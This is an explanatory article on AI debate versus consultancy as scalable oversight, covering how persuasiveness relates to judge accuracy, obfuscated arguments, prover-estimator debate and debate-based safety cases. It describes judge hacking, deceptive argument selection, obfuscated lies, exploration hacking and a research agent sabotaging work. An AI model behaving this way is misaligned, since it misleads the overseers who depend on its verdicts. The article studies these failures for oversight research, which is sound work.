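# Does training AI debaters to persuade make their judges more or less accurate?

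## Debate, consultancy and how persuasiveness is measured

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising an AI system whose answers the supervisor cannot check directly. Two models argue against each other before a judge, either a person or a weaker model, who decides which answer is right. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and nobody argues back. Both belong to the study of scalable oversight, meaning supervision that keeps working when AI systems know more than the people in charge of them.

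Once a language model has learned to predict text, developers commonly refine it by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or rank the model's answers, and training makes the model give highly rated kinds of answer more often. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how much help a human can give. People can demonstrate some tasks, and the model learns by imitation. They can judge other tasks but not demonstrate them, such as a backflip with a robot's joints, where anyone can watch the attempts and pick the best. Some tasks are harder still, because the answer may hide a flaw too subtle for a person to find.

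*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) argues that if raters cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones, RLHF will teach a model to sound truthful rather than to be truthful. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because a confident tone, a well-chosen quotation or agreement with the rater's opinions may earn approval more easily than a correct answer does. Replacing the human rater with a model does not reliably solve this problem, since machine labels can be brittle, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out. Winning approval by exploiting the judge's errors is called judge hacking, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) still describes preventing it as an open challenge.

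Debate is meant to help the judge by adding a second model, as capable as the first, that has an incentive to expose the first model's errors and omissions.

### One question, argued both ways

To test this, experimenters need a judge who knows less than the debaters and an answer key for checking the judge's verdicts. Much of the work uses QuALITY (Question Answering with Long Input Texts, Yes!), a collection of multiple-choice reading questions about long passages. Only the debaters can read the passage. The passages are science fiction stories, mostly decades old, so the judge can seldom guess the answer from general knowledge. Experimenters keep only the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and they select hard questions that readers with unlimited time got right but most readers with 45 seconds got wrong.

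A judge who cannot see the story may not be able to tell when a debater is making things up, so debaters can support their claims with verified quotes. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) uses a program that compares each quotation with the story, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and marks it as verified only if the words match exactly. The judge is told to trust only verified quotes. The program checks only the wording, so a debater can still use a genuine quote to support a false reading.

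Michael and colleagues published transcripts of one question argued under both debate and consultancy. People played all the roles in both sessions, and later experiments put models in the same roles. The story, "The Cool War", follows a Russian spy named Pashkov, and the question is why he sold small arms to some Cubans. The right answer is that he wanted a scapegoat for his own plans, and the wrong one is that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans.

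The judge began the debate at even odds. The debater with the right answer quoted a report that two Cuban agents had been arrested with a cache of arms and were claiming that a Russian had framed them. The opponent quoted Pashkov's own remark to the Cubans, which seemed more convincing, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge moved to 70% on the wrong answer, then to 60% on the right one after another exchange, and asked exactly how the framing had worked. The first debater then quoted the sentence in which Pashkov leaves an invoice, lifted from the Cubans, on the seat of a stolen car. The opponent did not contest it, and the judge finished at 99% on the right answer.

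In the consultancy, one person defended the wrong answer and nobody defended the right one. The consultant again relied on the remark about disturbances near the United States, returning to it whenever the judge wanted more. The judge was wary, and at one point asked what a dishonest debater would cite for the opposite answer. The consultant admitted that the Cubans end up under arrest, but left out the framing and the planted invoice. After eleven speeches the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, while noting that evidence might be missing. Evidence was missing, but the judge could hardly ask for a sentence without knowing that it existed. Michael and colleagues picked these transcripts by hand, so the pair shows how an opponent can help, but not how often one does.

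Experiments with models standardize the format. Khan and colleagues run three rounds in which both debaters write at the same time, seeing only the earlier rounds. A debater gets up to 150 words per argument and a consultant up to 300, so the judge reads about the same amount under either protocol. In their version of consultancy, the judge still asks questions between rounds, whereas *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) leaves the questions out.

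### Assigned sides and chosen answers

In all of these set-ups, the experimenter tells each participant which answer to defend, so one debater always argues for a false answer and a consultant does so half the time. Michael and colleagues intended this as a worst case of RLHF, since an ordinary model trained on human feedback might give the right answer far more often than not. The even split also means that a judge gains nothing by simply trusting the consultant.

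This arrangement is still artificial, and Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, suspect that it makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. They therefore also studied open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it would choose, and open debate, in which one debater defends the model's choice and the other must defend the opposite answer. Both are closer to what a developer would do in training, where nobody has an answer key for assigning wrong answers.

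More recent work often drops the pair of ready-made answers. Instead, one model, the proposer (some papers call it the generator), writes its own solution to a problem, and another, the critic, comments on it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the critic may agree with the proposal or attack it.

### A method of training

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train models. In their game, two agents receive a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning one agent's gain is the other's loss.

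The agents would improve by self-play, in which a model debates a copy of itself and learns from the verdicts. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Irving compared this with the self-play that made programs strong at chess and Go. The comparison also explains why a weak judge might be enough. A novice cannot assess a single move by AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go, but can count the score after it plays a full game against a copy of itself. Irving and colleagues hoped that honesty would turn out to be the best strategy for both sides in a debate.

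Under this proposal, the debating can stop once training is over. The model then states its answer, and the user takes it without hearing any argument. The ultimate goal of training on debates is to make those answers better.

Many of the experiments prompt existing models to argue, without any training, and then measure the judge's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues, who used this method, call it a proxy, because the theory of debate predicts accurate supervision only for debaters that have finished training on the judge's verdicts.

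### Win rate, Elo and two kinds of accuracy

The simplest measure of a debater's persuasiveness is its win rate, the share of debates in which the judge chooses the answer it defends. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues run each match twice with the sides swapped and average the results. A debater whose average win rate against another is above half counts as the more persuasive of the two. Calculating the win rate doesn't require knowing which answers are correct, so a developer could use it as a training target on questions that no human can answer.

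With many debaters, win rates against different opponents are hard to compare. Researchers borrow the Elo rating from chess, which gives every player one number and predicts results from the difference between two numbers:

$$\bar{\omega}_1 = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}$$

Here $\bar{\omega}_1$ is the first debater's win rate against the second, averaged over both assignments of sides, and $E_1$ and $E_2$ are their ratings. Equal ratings predict a win rate of 50%, a lead of 100 points predicts about 64%, and a lead of 400 points about 91%. Khan and colleagues choose the ratings whose predicted win rates are closest to the observed ones. Only differences between ratings matter, so they set one model's rating to zero.

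An experimenter with the answer key can also give each model two ratings, one for matches where it defends the right answer and one for matches where it defends the wrong one. The gap between the two ratings measures the model's truth advantage, which is how much more it wins when it defends the right answer.

Judge accuracy is the share of cases in which the judge's verdict matches the correct answer. For debate, experimenters measure it in self-play, so that neither side has the more skilful advocate. Consultancy has only one advocate, and the result depends heavily on which answer that advocate defends. Khan et al. and Arnesen et al. therefore average the judge's accuracy over cases where the consultant is right and cases where the consultant is wrong, weighting the two groups equally.

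That averaging has a consequence worth working out. Suppose the judge agrees with consultants who are right in a share $p$ of cases, and with consultants who are wrong in a share $q$. Then

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{p + q}{2}, \qquad \text{judge accuracy} = \frac{p + (1 - q)}{2}$$

A consultant that always wins has $p = q = 1$, and its judge is right 50% of the time. A consultant that wins 90% of the time limits the judge's accuracy to at most 60%, because even if it wins every time it argues for the right answer, it must also win 80% of the time it argues for the wrong one. Once the win rate exceeds 50%, any further gain in persuasiveness lowers the judge's maximum possible accuracy, whatever the consultant has learned to do.

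Debate has no such ceiling. When a model debates a copy of itself, one copy wins and the other loses, so the model's overall win rate stays at 50% however good it becomes. Judge accuracy is the win rate of the copy arguing for the right answer. Researchers therefore need matches between different models to measure persuasiveness, and matches between identical models to measure accuracy.

Proposer accuracy is the share of the proposer's own answers that are correct, regardless of the judge's verdict. It makes sense only where the model chooses what to argue for. In an invented example with 100 problems, the proposer solves 80 before training and the judge accepts every answer, so proposer and judge accuracy are both 80%. After training, the proposer solves 90, but a critic persuades the judge to reject 30 of those correct solutions, and the judge still accepts the 10 wrong ones. Proposer accuracy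 has risen to 90%, while judge accuracy has fallen to 60%. That might satisfy someone who wants a model with better answers, but not someone who needs reliable verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training with an AI as the rater, focuses on proposer accuracy in its main results, whereas Khan and colleagues measured only judge accuracy.

### Making a model more persuasive

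The easiest way to make a debater more persuasive is best-of-N. The model writes N versions of an argument, a scoring model estimates how convincing a judge would find each, and the experimenter keeps the top one. The debater itself does not change. A larger N means stronger selection, so researchers can vary N to produce debaters ranging from ordinary to very persuasive from a single model. Researchers often use best-of-N as a substitute for training, but it can only select from what the model already writes.

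Preference training changes the model. Arnesen and colleagues used a form of direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of texts. Their model writes two speeches for the same side at the same point in a debate, and the better speech is the one that leaves the judge more confident in that side at the end of the debate. Training makes the better speech more probable relative to the other, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The training doesn't use the correct answer, so it rewards speeches only for convincing the judge.

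In reinforcement learning, the model argues, the judge gives a verdict, and the verdict becomes a reward or a penalty. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make arguments like the rewarded ones more likely, and the process repeats over many rounds. Basic DPO learns from a stored set of comparisons, but here the model keeps producing new arguments to learn from as it changes. It can end up with tactics, good or bad, that the original model almost never used. In a debate, the opponent is usually learning at the same time but the judge usually is not, so any weakness in the judge can be exploited throughout training.

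In several experiments that used these methods, judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but their accuracy stayed flat or fell as consultants became more persuasive.

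## What theory predicts and what judge accuracy can reveal

Irving and colleagues rest their case for debate on the claim that, in a debate, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, making both debaters more skilful should help the truthful side more than the lying side, and the judge should be right more often. The claim gives no reason to expect the same improvement in consultancy, where the consultant has no opponent. The experimental contrast between debate and consultancy fits the theory but supports it less than it appears to, partly because the theory is about debaters that have finished training, and partly because some of the contrast follows from how experimenters calculate accuracy.

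### Harder to lie than to refute a lie

Irving and colleagues illustrate the claim with a debate about counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says that there are 80,000 primes below one million, when the true count is 78,498. The judge cannot count them. The rules also require Alice to say how many are below 500,000, and subtracting that from her total gives her count for the upper half. Because her total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about twenty rounds, they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, and the judge checks it. Alice cannot defend the false total, even though the judge only adds, subtracts and tests one number.

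The full justification for the right answer is a tree with a million endpoints, but the debate needs to follow only one path through it because Bob chooses the path. Irving and colleagues generalize this point using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge who can do only quick computations can check a short proof if someone supplies it. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains every problem solvable with a modest amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy, since people are not algorithms and no real debater is perfect.

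### What an honest equilibrium requires

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Irving and colleagues hope that in every equilibrium of the debate game, both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

Suppose two equally skilled debaters each choose an answer to a question. When one defends the right answer and the other a wrong one, the judge sides with the right answer with probability $t$. When both defend the same answer, each wins half the time. Against an honest opponent, a debater wins with probability 1/2 by being honest and $1-t$ by lying. Against a liar, those probabilities are $t$ and 1/2. So if $t$ is above 1/2, honesty is the better choice whatever the opponent does, and if $t$ is below 1/2, lying is. The condition that $t$ is above 1/2 applies to each question separately, and it has to hold for the best lie and the best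 reply the debaters can find, which may be much better than the ones they usually produce.

The calculation assumes that debaters choose what to argue for. They do in the original game, so nobody is rewarded specifically for fooling the judge. But a debater assigned a wrong answer cannot respond to losing by switching to the right one, and can only get better at defending wrong answers. Irving and colleagues nevertheless assigned sides in their experiment, because if the honest side beats every possible liar, an optimal debater would choose honesty when given the choice. The inference is sound, but it requires the honest side to beat even liars more capable than any the experimenters have built.

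The judge must also be able to settle the last disputed step. This is easy when the step is whether 7 is prime, but people tend to accept an argument more readily when they already believe its conclusion. A debate that follows one line of argument may also end on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Some questions depend on many weak pieces of evidence together, so no single step decides them. Irving and colleagues suggest that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can achieve. Actual judges vary in whether they are above this threshold. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports gains for people but mixed results for weaker models.

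If a question is too hard to settle, an honest debater should say so. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully defends the admission. An experiment that forces a choice between two answers does not allow this.

Finally, training has to reach the equilibrium and stay there. Irving and colleagues describe how it might fail to stay there if both debaters learn to be honest and, with no lies to rebut, gradually lose the ability to expose lies. One then goes back to lying and wins for a while. Even if training avoids such cycles, it will only get close to optimal play. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters near the equilibrium would miss some arguments without trying to mislead, but they admit that this hope is "far from a solid argument".

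### Obfuscated arguments

To say which half of Alice's count is wrong in the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know something about the correct count for each half. Irving and colleagues' theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming he has unlimited computing power.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano report on trials of the game with human debaters and judges, in which many of the questions were about physics. Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. One trick was to make an ambiguous statement and choose its meaning later, once it was clear which meaning would help. To counter this, the researchers added cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent that doesn't know how the debate has gone since the statement. But they found no fix for what they call obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know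 the conclusion is false but neither can find the flawed step.

They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a number so large that neither debater can factor it. A quick test shows that it is not prime. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, picks a value X, and argues that no factor lies below X and none lies above it. At least one of these statements is false, but the honest debater cannot tell which without finding a factor. The dishonest debater can then split whichever range the honest debater challenges in the same way. An honest debater who guesses each time will almost always end up in a range that contains no factor. The judge checks that last step, finds it correct, and sides with the dishonest debater.

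Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would defeat debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. They worry more about the physics questions, where they could apparently construct obfuscated arguments every time. To build one, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then argues that the subclaim supports the answer. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to prove almost anything.

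An honest argument can look the same to the judge as a dishonest one. It may also be long, and a single error may invalidate it, while an opponent insists there must be an error somewhere. In the honest arguments Barnes and Christiano sketched, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a final step for the honest side to win.

If debaters learned to obfuscate, they would win more often by lying, and judge accuracy would fall as they became more persuasive. The experiments on short stories probably gave them little opportunity to obfuscate. The honest debater can search the whole story for the relevant passage, and three rounds leave little space for a long chain of subclaims. Rising judge accuracy in those experiments therefore doesn't show that debate can withstand obfuscation.

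### Protocols that limit obfuscation

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops the assumption of unlimited computing power. In its protocols, the honest debater can win with a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, even if the dishonest debater uses exponentially many. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check, whereas in the prime-counting debate most of it goes unspoken. For a large piece of software, they would have to explain why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

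*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that keeps debate's efficiency but no longer requires the opponent to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, states an answer and breaks her argument into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She then breaks that subclaim down, and Bob gives new probabilities. Alice gains if these conflict with his earlier estimate in the direction she predicted, and loses if they conflict in the other direction. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's new estimate. Alice also receives a reward at the start that depends on how well Bob's opening estimate agrees with her answer.

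Suppose one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points and she earns very little. She could earn more only if she knew which subclaim was false, but the obfuscated argument worked because she didn't know.

Bob's caution can also defeat good arguments. If a conclusion needs all ten subclaims to be true, a 10% doubt about each can be enough to overturn it. The protocol therefore requires stable arguments. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. The argument with ten subclaims has $\rho = 10$.

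Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast such fragile arguments with a review of medical studies, two-thirds of which find that a drug works. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. In the worst case, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion always changes, so $\rho = 4$ however many studies there are.

Their main result is that if Alice has a stable argument and can answer all of its subclaims, she answers almost every question correctly in every approximate equilibrium of the game. In these equilibria, Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob gives his best response. When only unstable arguments are available, Alice loses on average even if she is right, so the protocol errs towards rejecting true answers. An earlier version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, which the current version corrects.

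Stability also makes training more practical. In ordinary recursive debate with ten subclaims a round and five rounds, an opponent who challenges subclaims at random finds a single hidden flaw about once in 100,000 debates. With $\rho = 4$, the new protocol needs roughly $4^5$, or about 1,000, debates for a useful training signal. But the computation Bob needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round, so each round can have only a few. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists, and it constructs him using the true answers, which nobody would have during training.

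Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, averaged over questions, the payoffs reward Alice, the proposer, for answering correctly. They do not prove that the judge picks the right side on every question. So the theory predicts the proposer's accuracy at equilibrium, and judge accuracy during training is indirect evidence at best. In some of the 2026 reinforcement learning runs, the proposer's answers improved while the judge became less accurate.

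### How safety plans use the trend

Google DeepMind's strategy paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), makes debate the main focus of the company's research on supervising systems that outperform people. Its stated reasons are debate's theoretical properties and the opportunity to study parts of debate with existing language models, and they do not include the rise in judge accuracy as debaters become more persuasive.

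Its survey of the experiments is cautious. It cites Kenton and colleagues' finding that debate does not significantly outperform asking the judge directly when the judge can see everything the debaters can. It also cites a mostly negative study in which people without coding experience judged debates about code, and puts the gain from Arnesen and colleagues' self-play training at about 4%. It says only that researchers are still trying to find out whether the central claim about lying and refuting holds.

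A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. They argue that training would bring the agent to an approximate equilibrium of the debate game, where only a small share of its answers would be wrong. Continued training during deployment would keep that share small, and the company would use the agent only where a few errors could not cause a disaster.

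No step of this argument relies on more persuasive debaters having made judges more accurate. To show that debaters at equilibrium are honest, Buhl and colleagues want a mathematical proof and evidence that the human judges make few systematic errors. To show that training has reached an equilibrium, they would check that further training brings diminishing returns. They would also try to rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a highly rewarded strategy so that training cannot reinforce it, but they don't yet know how.

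Buhl and colleagues cite Khan, Arnesen and Michael and their colleagues as some evidence that debate improves accuracy when debaters know more than the judge, but add that the benefit has not generalized to settings with a smaller information gap or none. They conclude that their argument is not strong with current techniques. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also makes limited claims for its experiments, which test only whether debate gives a weak judge a more accurate signal for training. That signal is one of many things a safety case would need.

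### The ceiling on consultancy

The consultancy half of the contrast has a partly mathematical explanation. A consultant that wins more than half its cases must be winning some in which it is wrong, and this caps the judge's accuracy. If $w$ is the win rate and $a$ is judge accuracy, the cap is

$$a \le \frac{3}{2} - w$$

If an experimenter selects consultants for winning and their win rate keeps rising, judge accuracy will therefore eventually fall, even if the consultants never learn any deceptive tricks.

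The cap doesn't explain every fall in accuracy, because accuracy can be well below it. With Khan and colleagues' most persuasive consultants, the language model judge was right 54% of the time. The cap is that low only if the consultant wins 96% of its cases. At any lower win rate, the judge is less accurate than the cap requires, and the arguments themselves must explain part of the fall. Khan and colleagues found that selection helped consultants more when they were wrong than when they were right. However, they fitted their downward trend line with an added artificial point at a 100% win rate and 50% accuracy, which is true by definition and gives no information about the consultants they tested.

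Self-play debate has no such cap, and accuracy there can rise only if the truth advantage grows. The 76% accuracy that Khan and colleagues report for their best debaters with a language model judge corresponds to a truth advantage of 52 percentage points. On the Elo scale, the gap between defending the right answer and defending the wrong one is

$$400 \log_{10}\frac{0.76}{0.24} \approx 200 \text{ points}$$

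Mathematically, this gap need not grow with persuasiveness. If both sides became better advocates by the same amount, accuracy would not change. The rise in accuracy under debate is therefore more informative than the fall under consultancy.

Because of this cap, accuracy can be low even when being right helps the consultant a lot. In an invented example, the judge accepts the consultant's answer 98% of the time when it is right and 82% of the time when it is wrong. The win rate is 90%, but accuracy is only 58%. Converted to Elo, being right is worth about 410 points to this consultant, twice as much as it is worth to debaters whose judge is right 76% of the time. The consultant is much more convincing when it is right, but it is so convincing either way that the judge gets little benefit. A developer who needs reliable verdicts should still prefer the debate, but comparing the two accuracy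 figures would wrongly lead someone to conclude that being right helps the debaters more than the consultant.

The same cap would appear in debate if the debaters were badly mismatched. If a strong debater beats a weak one 90% of the time, averaged over both assignments of sides, the judge can be right in at most 60% of those matches. Khan and colleagues avoid this by measuring debate accuracy only in self-play, so they measure a debater's persuasiveness and its judge's accuracy in separate matches. For consultants, they calculate win rate and accuracy from the same verdicts. The trend lines for debate and consultancy therefore don't show the same relationship, and some of the difference in slope arises because debaters face an equal opponent and consultants face none.

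### The same accuracy with different incentives

Khan and colleagues call their debate result weak evidence that optimal play would produce truthful information. One reason for caution is that an average over questions cannot show whether honesty is the best strategy on each one.

Judges could average 77% accuracy on 100 questions in different ways. In one case, the debater defending the correct answer wins 77% of debates on every question. In another, that debater always wins on 77 questions and always loses on the other 23. The accuracy, the truth advantage and the Elo gap are the same in both cases. But if debaters can choose their answers, they win more often with the correct answer on every question in the first case, so fully trained debaters would answer all 100 correctly. In the second case, they win with a wrong answer on 23 questions, and debaters that can recognize those questions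 would answer them incorrectly.

A debater without the skill to tell the 23 questions from the rest does best by always being honest, since honesty wins 77% of the time overall. More training might teach it to tell them apart, and its answers would then get worse as it got better at winning. We could not predict this decline from measurements on weaker debaters.

If the truth wins every debate on 55 of 100 questions and 49% of debates on the other 45, average accuracy is still about 77%, but lying is the better strategy on nearly half the questions. Low average accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that lying is the better strategy, either. If the truth wins 51% of debates on every question, honesty is always the best strategy, although debaters would need a huge number of verdicts to learn that.

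Irving and colleagues' own experiment shows something like the 77-question case. The judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from six visible pixels. One player named the correct digit, the other named a wrong one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. A search program chose the moves, so both sides played close to their best. For each image, the researchers tried all nine possible lies and gave the liar the win if any of them fooled the judge. The judge's accuracy was 59.4% with randomly chosen pixels and 88.9% after debate.

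Most successful lies were claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9, and a 4 was particularly easy to pass off as a 9. The honest player won on most images, but on about one in nine, a lie won against strong play. A debater free to choose its digit could learn to lie about those images.

### What a better test would measure

This experiment is a better model for testing an honest equilibrium than the usual average, because it checks whether any lie wins on each image. With language models, whose arguments vary between attempts, experimenters would have to repeat each debate. If the truth wins 77% of debates on a question, about 25 repetitions will usually be enough to show that it wins more than half. They could then report the share of questions on which the truth usually loses, and whether that share shrinks or grows as the debaters become more persuasive, since judge accuracy could rise in either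 case.

The debaters should also choose their positions, as the proposer and critic do in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. But a judge who accepts everything will then look accurate if most of the answers are right. The paper's experiments use a score that weights the judge's performance on right and wrong answers equally. A test of the equilibrium would also need to measure the proposer's accuracy, which is what the theory predicts.

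The hardest part is testing debaters that have finished learning, and Khan and colleagues' debaters were far from finished. When their human judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, the most common cause was that the debater defending the right answer had argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotes.

Buhl and colleagues suggest checking for convergence by freezing Alice and continuing to train Bob against her. If her reward barely falls, she was probably already playing close to her best. Experimenters could look for winning lies in the same way, by freezing an honest debater and the judge and training an opponent to win with wrong answers. If the opponent starts winning on some questions, honesty is not yet a stable strategy on those questions. If it never does, there may be no winning lie to find, or the opponent may not have tried it. An opponent that is exploration hacking would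 fail to try it, and win rates alone can't distinguish that from the absence of a winning lie.

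## Selecting the most persuasive arguments without training

Khan and colleagues were the first to report that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, and less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. They varied persuasiveness without training, mainly by using best-of-N to select persuasive arguments. This method was practical to try on many debaters, but the results don't show whether training would have the same effect.

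### Twenty debaters from four models

Khan and colleagues made 20 debaters from GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3 by varying how much selection each one received. For best-of-N, they generated up to 32 versions of each argument, and GPT-4-Turbo chose among them without reading the story, which the judge had not read either.

The two debaters write at the same time, so the selecting model could not see the opponent's upcoming argument. Khan and colleagues used a fixed line in its place, in which the opponent merely insists on being right. Selection therefore favoured arguments that looked strong beside an empty reply, whether or not a good reply would rebut them.

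Some debaters used critique-and-refinement, alone or combined with best-of-N. A critic that had read the story wrote up to 16 comments on a draft, the selecting model chose the most helpful comment, and the debater revised the draft. Debaters using this method were less persuasive than those using best-of-N. Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that models are better at recognizing a good argument than at writing criticism that improves a weak one.

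Khan and colleagues ran a Swiss tournament, in which each debater meets opponents with a similar record. It took 40 matches over four rounds, compared with the 190 needed to match every debater against every other. Each match covered 291 questions, and GPT-4-Turbo judged. They calculated Elo ratings from the results, then measured judge accuracy in self-play on 400 other questions. Using separate questions meant that a debater could not get both a high rating and an accurate judge just because one set of questions happened to suit it.

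### Opposite trends

Judge accuracy in the self-play debates rose with the debater's rating. The truth advantage rose too, meaning that stronger debaters had improved more at defending right answers than at defending wrong ones. The judge was right 76% of the time with GPT-4-Turbo debaters using best-of-16, 54% with a GPT-4-Turbo consultant using best-of-16, and 48% with only the question and the two answers. A judge that could read the story scored about 93%. The headline comparison used only about 50 questions, so sampling error alone could shift each figure by about six percentage points. However, debate also beat consultancy on the set of 400 questions, and it did so with human judges too.

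GPT-4-Turbo both selected the arguments and judged them, so the selection might have favored arguments that worked especially well on that model. To check, Khan and colleagues gave the same debates to Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had not helped select the arguments. These judges were less accurate, but their accuracy also rose with the debaters' ratings. They were also worse at telling strong debaters from weak ones. When GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-32 debated GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-8, the GPT-4-Turbo judge sided with the stronger debater in 82% of its verdicts, compared with 75% for Claude 2.1 and 70% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

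It still mattered which model selected the arguments. When GPT-4-Base, which lacks the later training that makes a model follow instructions, made the selections, the GPT-4-Turbo judge became less accurate and the upward trend weakened. Khan and colleagues attribute this to differences between the two models' preferences. But GPT-4-Base also tends to choose whichever answer comes first, so it may just have been bad at selecting. For this comparison, Khan and colleagues reused the ratings from the original tournament, although a different selector would probably have changed them.

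Selection had the opposite effect with consultants. As N grew, consultants became more persuasive, and they gained more when defending the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained on human feedback already argue well for right answers but poorly for wrong ones, so selection has more room to improve arguments for wrong answers, partly by finding deceptive arguments that the model seldom writes.

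Taking a majority vote over several of the judge's verdicts raised accuracy by about four percentage points in debate but lowered it by up to half a point in consultancy. Voting removes errors that vary from one attempt to the next, so the judge probably made the same mistakes about consultants each time.

### Testing the debate trend

Language model judges tend to prefer long arguments. When Khan and colleagues asked debaters for 100, 200 or 300 words, ratings went up with length. Without a limit, best-of-N would have picked longer arguments, and some of the apparent gain in persuasiveness would have come from length. So they asked debaters for 100 words, rejected arguments under 70 or over 150, and shortened overlong ones when too few acceptable arguments remained. After that, length can explain little of the trend. But the experimenters knew about this bias and corrected for it. A judge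 may have other biases that nobody has noticed, and best-of-N could still favor arguments that benefit from them.

Verified quotes had a larger effect on the judge's accuracy. Khan and colleagues compared ordinary debates with debates in which the models could use only quotes or only their own words. The judge was most accurate when it saw only quotes and least accurate when it saw only the debaters' own words, because the wrong side could lie more easily without quotes. Adding the debaters' own words to the quotes therefore helped the wrong side more than the right one.

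This suggests that the useful part of persuasiveness in these experiments was choosing good evidence. The more persuasive debaters used more verified quotes and longer ones, while weaker debaters more often invented or repeated quotes. A judge has little reason to believe a debater who misquotes the story, even one with the right answer, so better quoting by both sides should make judges more accurate. On a question with no text to quote from, greater persuasiveness might consist mostly of better prose.

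Under Khan and colleagues' first instructions, the judge gave unverified quotes as much weight as verified ones, and changing the labels did not affect its accuracy. They rewrote the instructions until relabelling one side's quotes as unverified made the judge less likely to choose that side. They accept that the result is limited to debates with verifiable evidence, since without it a debater could invent a whole alternative story. Their attempts on other datasets, where the judge had the same information as the debaters, mostly failed.

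Training on human feedback had also made the debaters somewhat honest. Debaters defending a wrong answer sometimes conceded, even when told not to, and each concession led the judge to the correct answer. In an early trial with different prompts for the two sides, advice on deception raised judge accuracy, mainly because the debater on the wrong side admitted it was wrong. Khan and colleagues responded by giving both sides the same prompt and choosing prompts by Elo rating, since a debater that concedes loses matches.

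Concessions cannot easily explain the rise in judge accuracy under debate. Selection removes concessions because they persuade nobody, and removing them should strengthen the wrong side and make the judge less accurate. Removing them could explain some of the fall in accuracy under consultancy. The larger worry is that the debaters' honesty training may have restrained their lying in ways less visible than a concession. Khan and colleagues say they do not know whether debate would work with deceptive models.

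The trend is also hard to read among the strongest debaters. The biggest differences in rating came from the underlying model, with GPT-4-Turbo ahead of the others, so the upward trend partly compares more capable models with less capable ones. Selection helped the weaker models a great deal. GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 beat its own unselected version in 77% of cases. For GPT-4-Turbo, the gains had almost run out by best-of-8:

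| GPT-4-Turbo match | Win rate of the debater with more selection |
|---|---|
| Best-of-16 against best-of-4 | 53.4% |
| Best-of-16 against best-of-8 | 50.4% |
| Best-of-32 against best-of-8 | 50.9% |
| Best-of-32 against best-of-16 | 49.5% |

Khan and colleagues note that they sampled the 32 versions with more randomness than the 16, which may have lowered their quality. The top three debaters were about equally persuasive, so comparing them shows almost nothing about how further persuasiveness would affect accuracy. Arnesen and colleagues call the relationship between persuasiveness and accuracy ambiguous for GPT-4-level debaters. This gap is serious because the case for debate depends on what happens as models get stronger.

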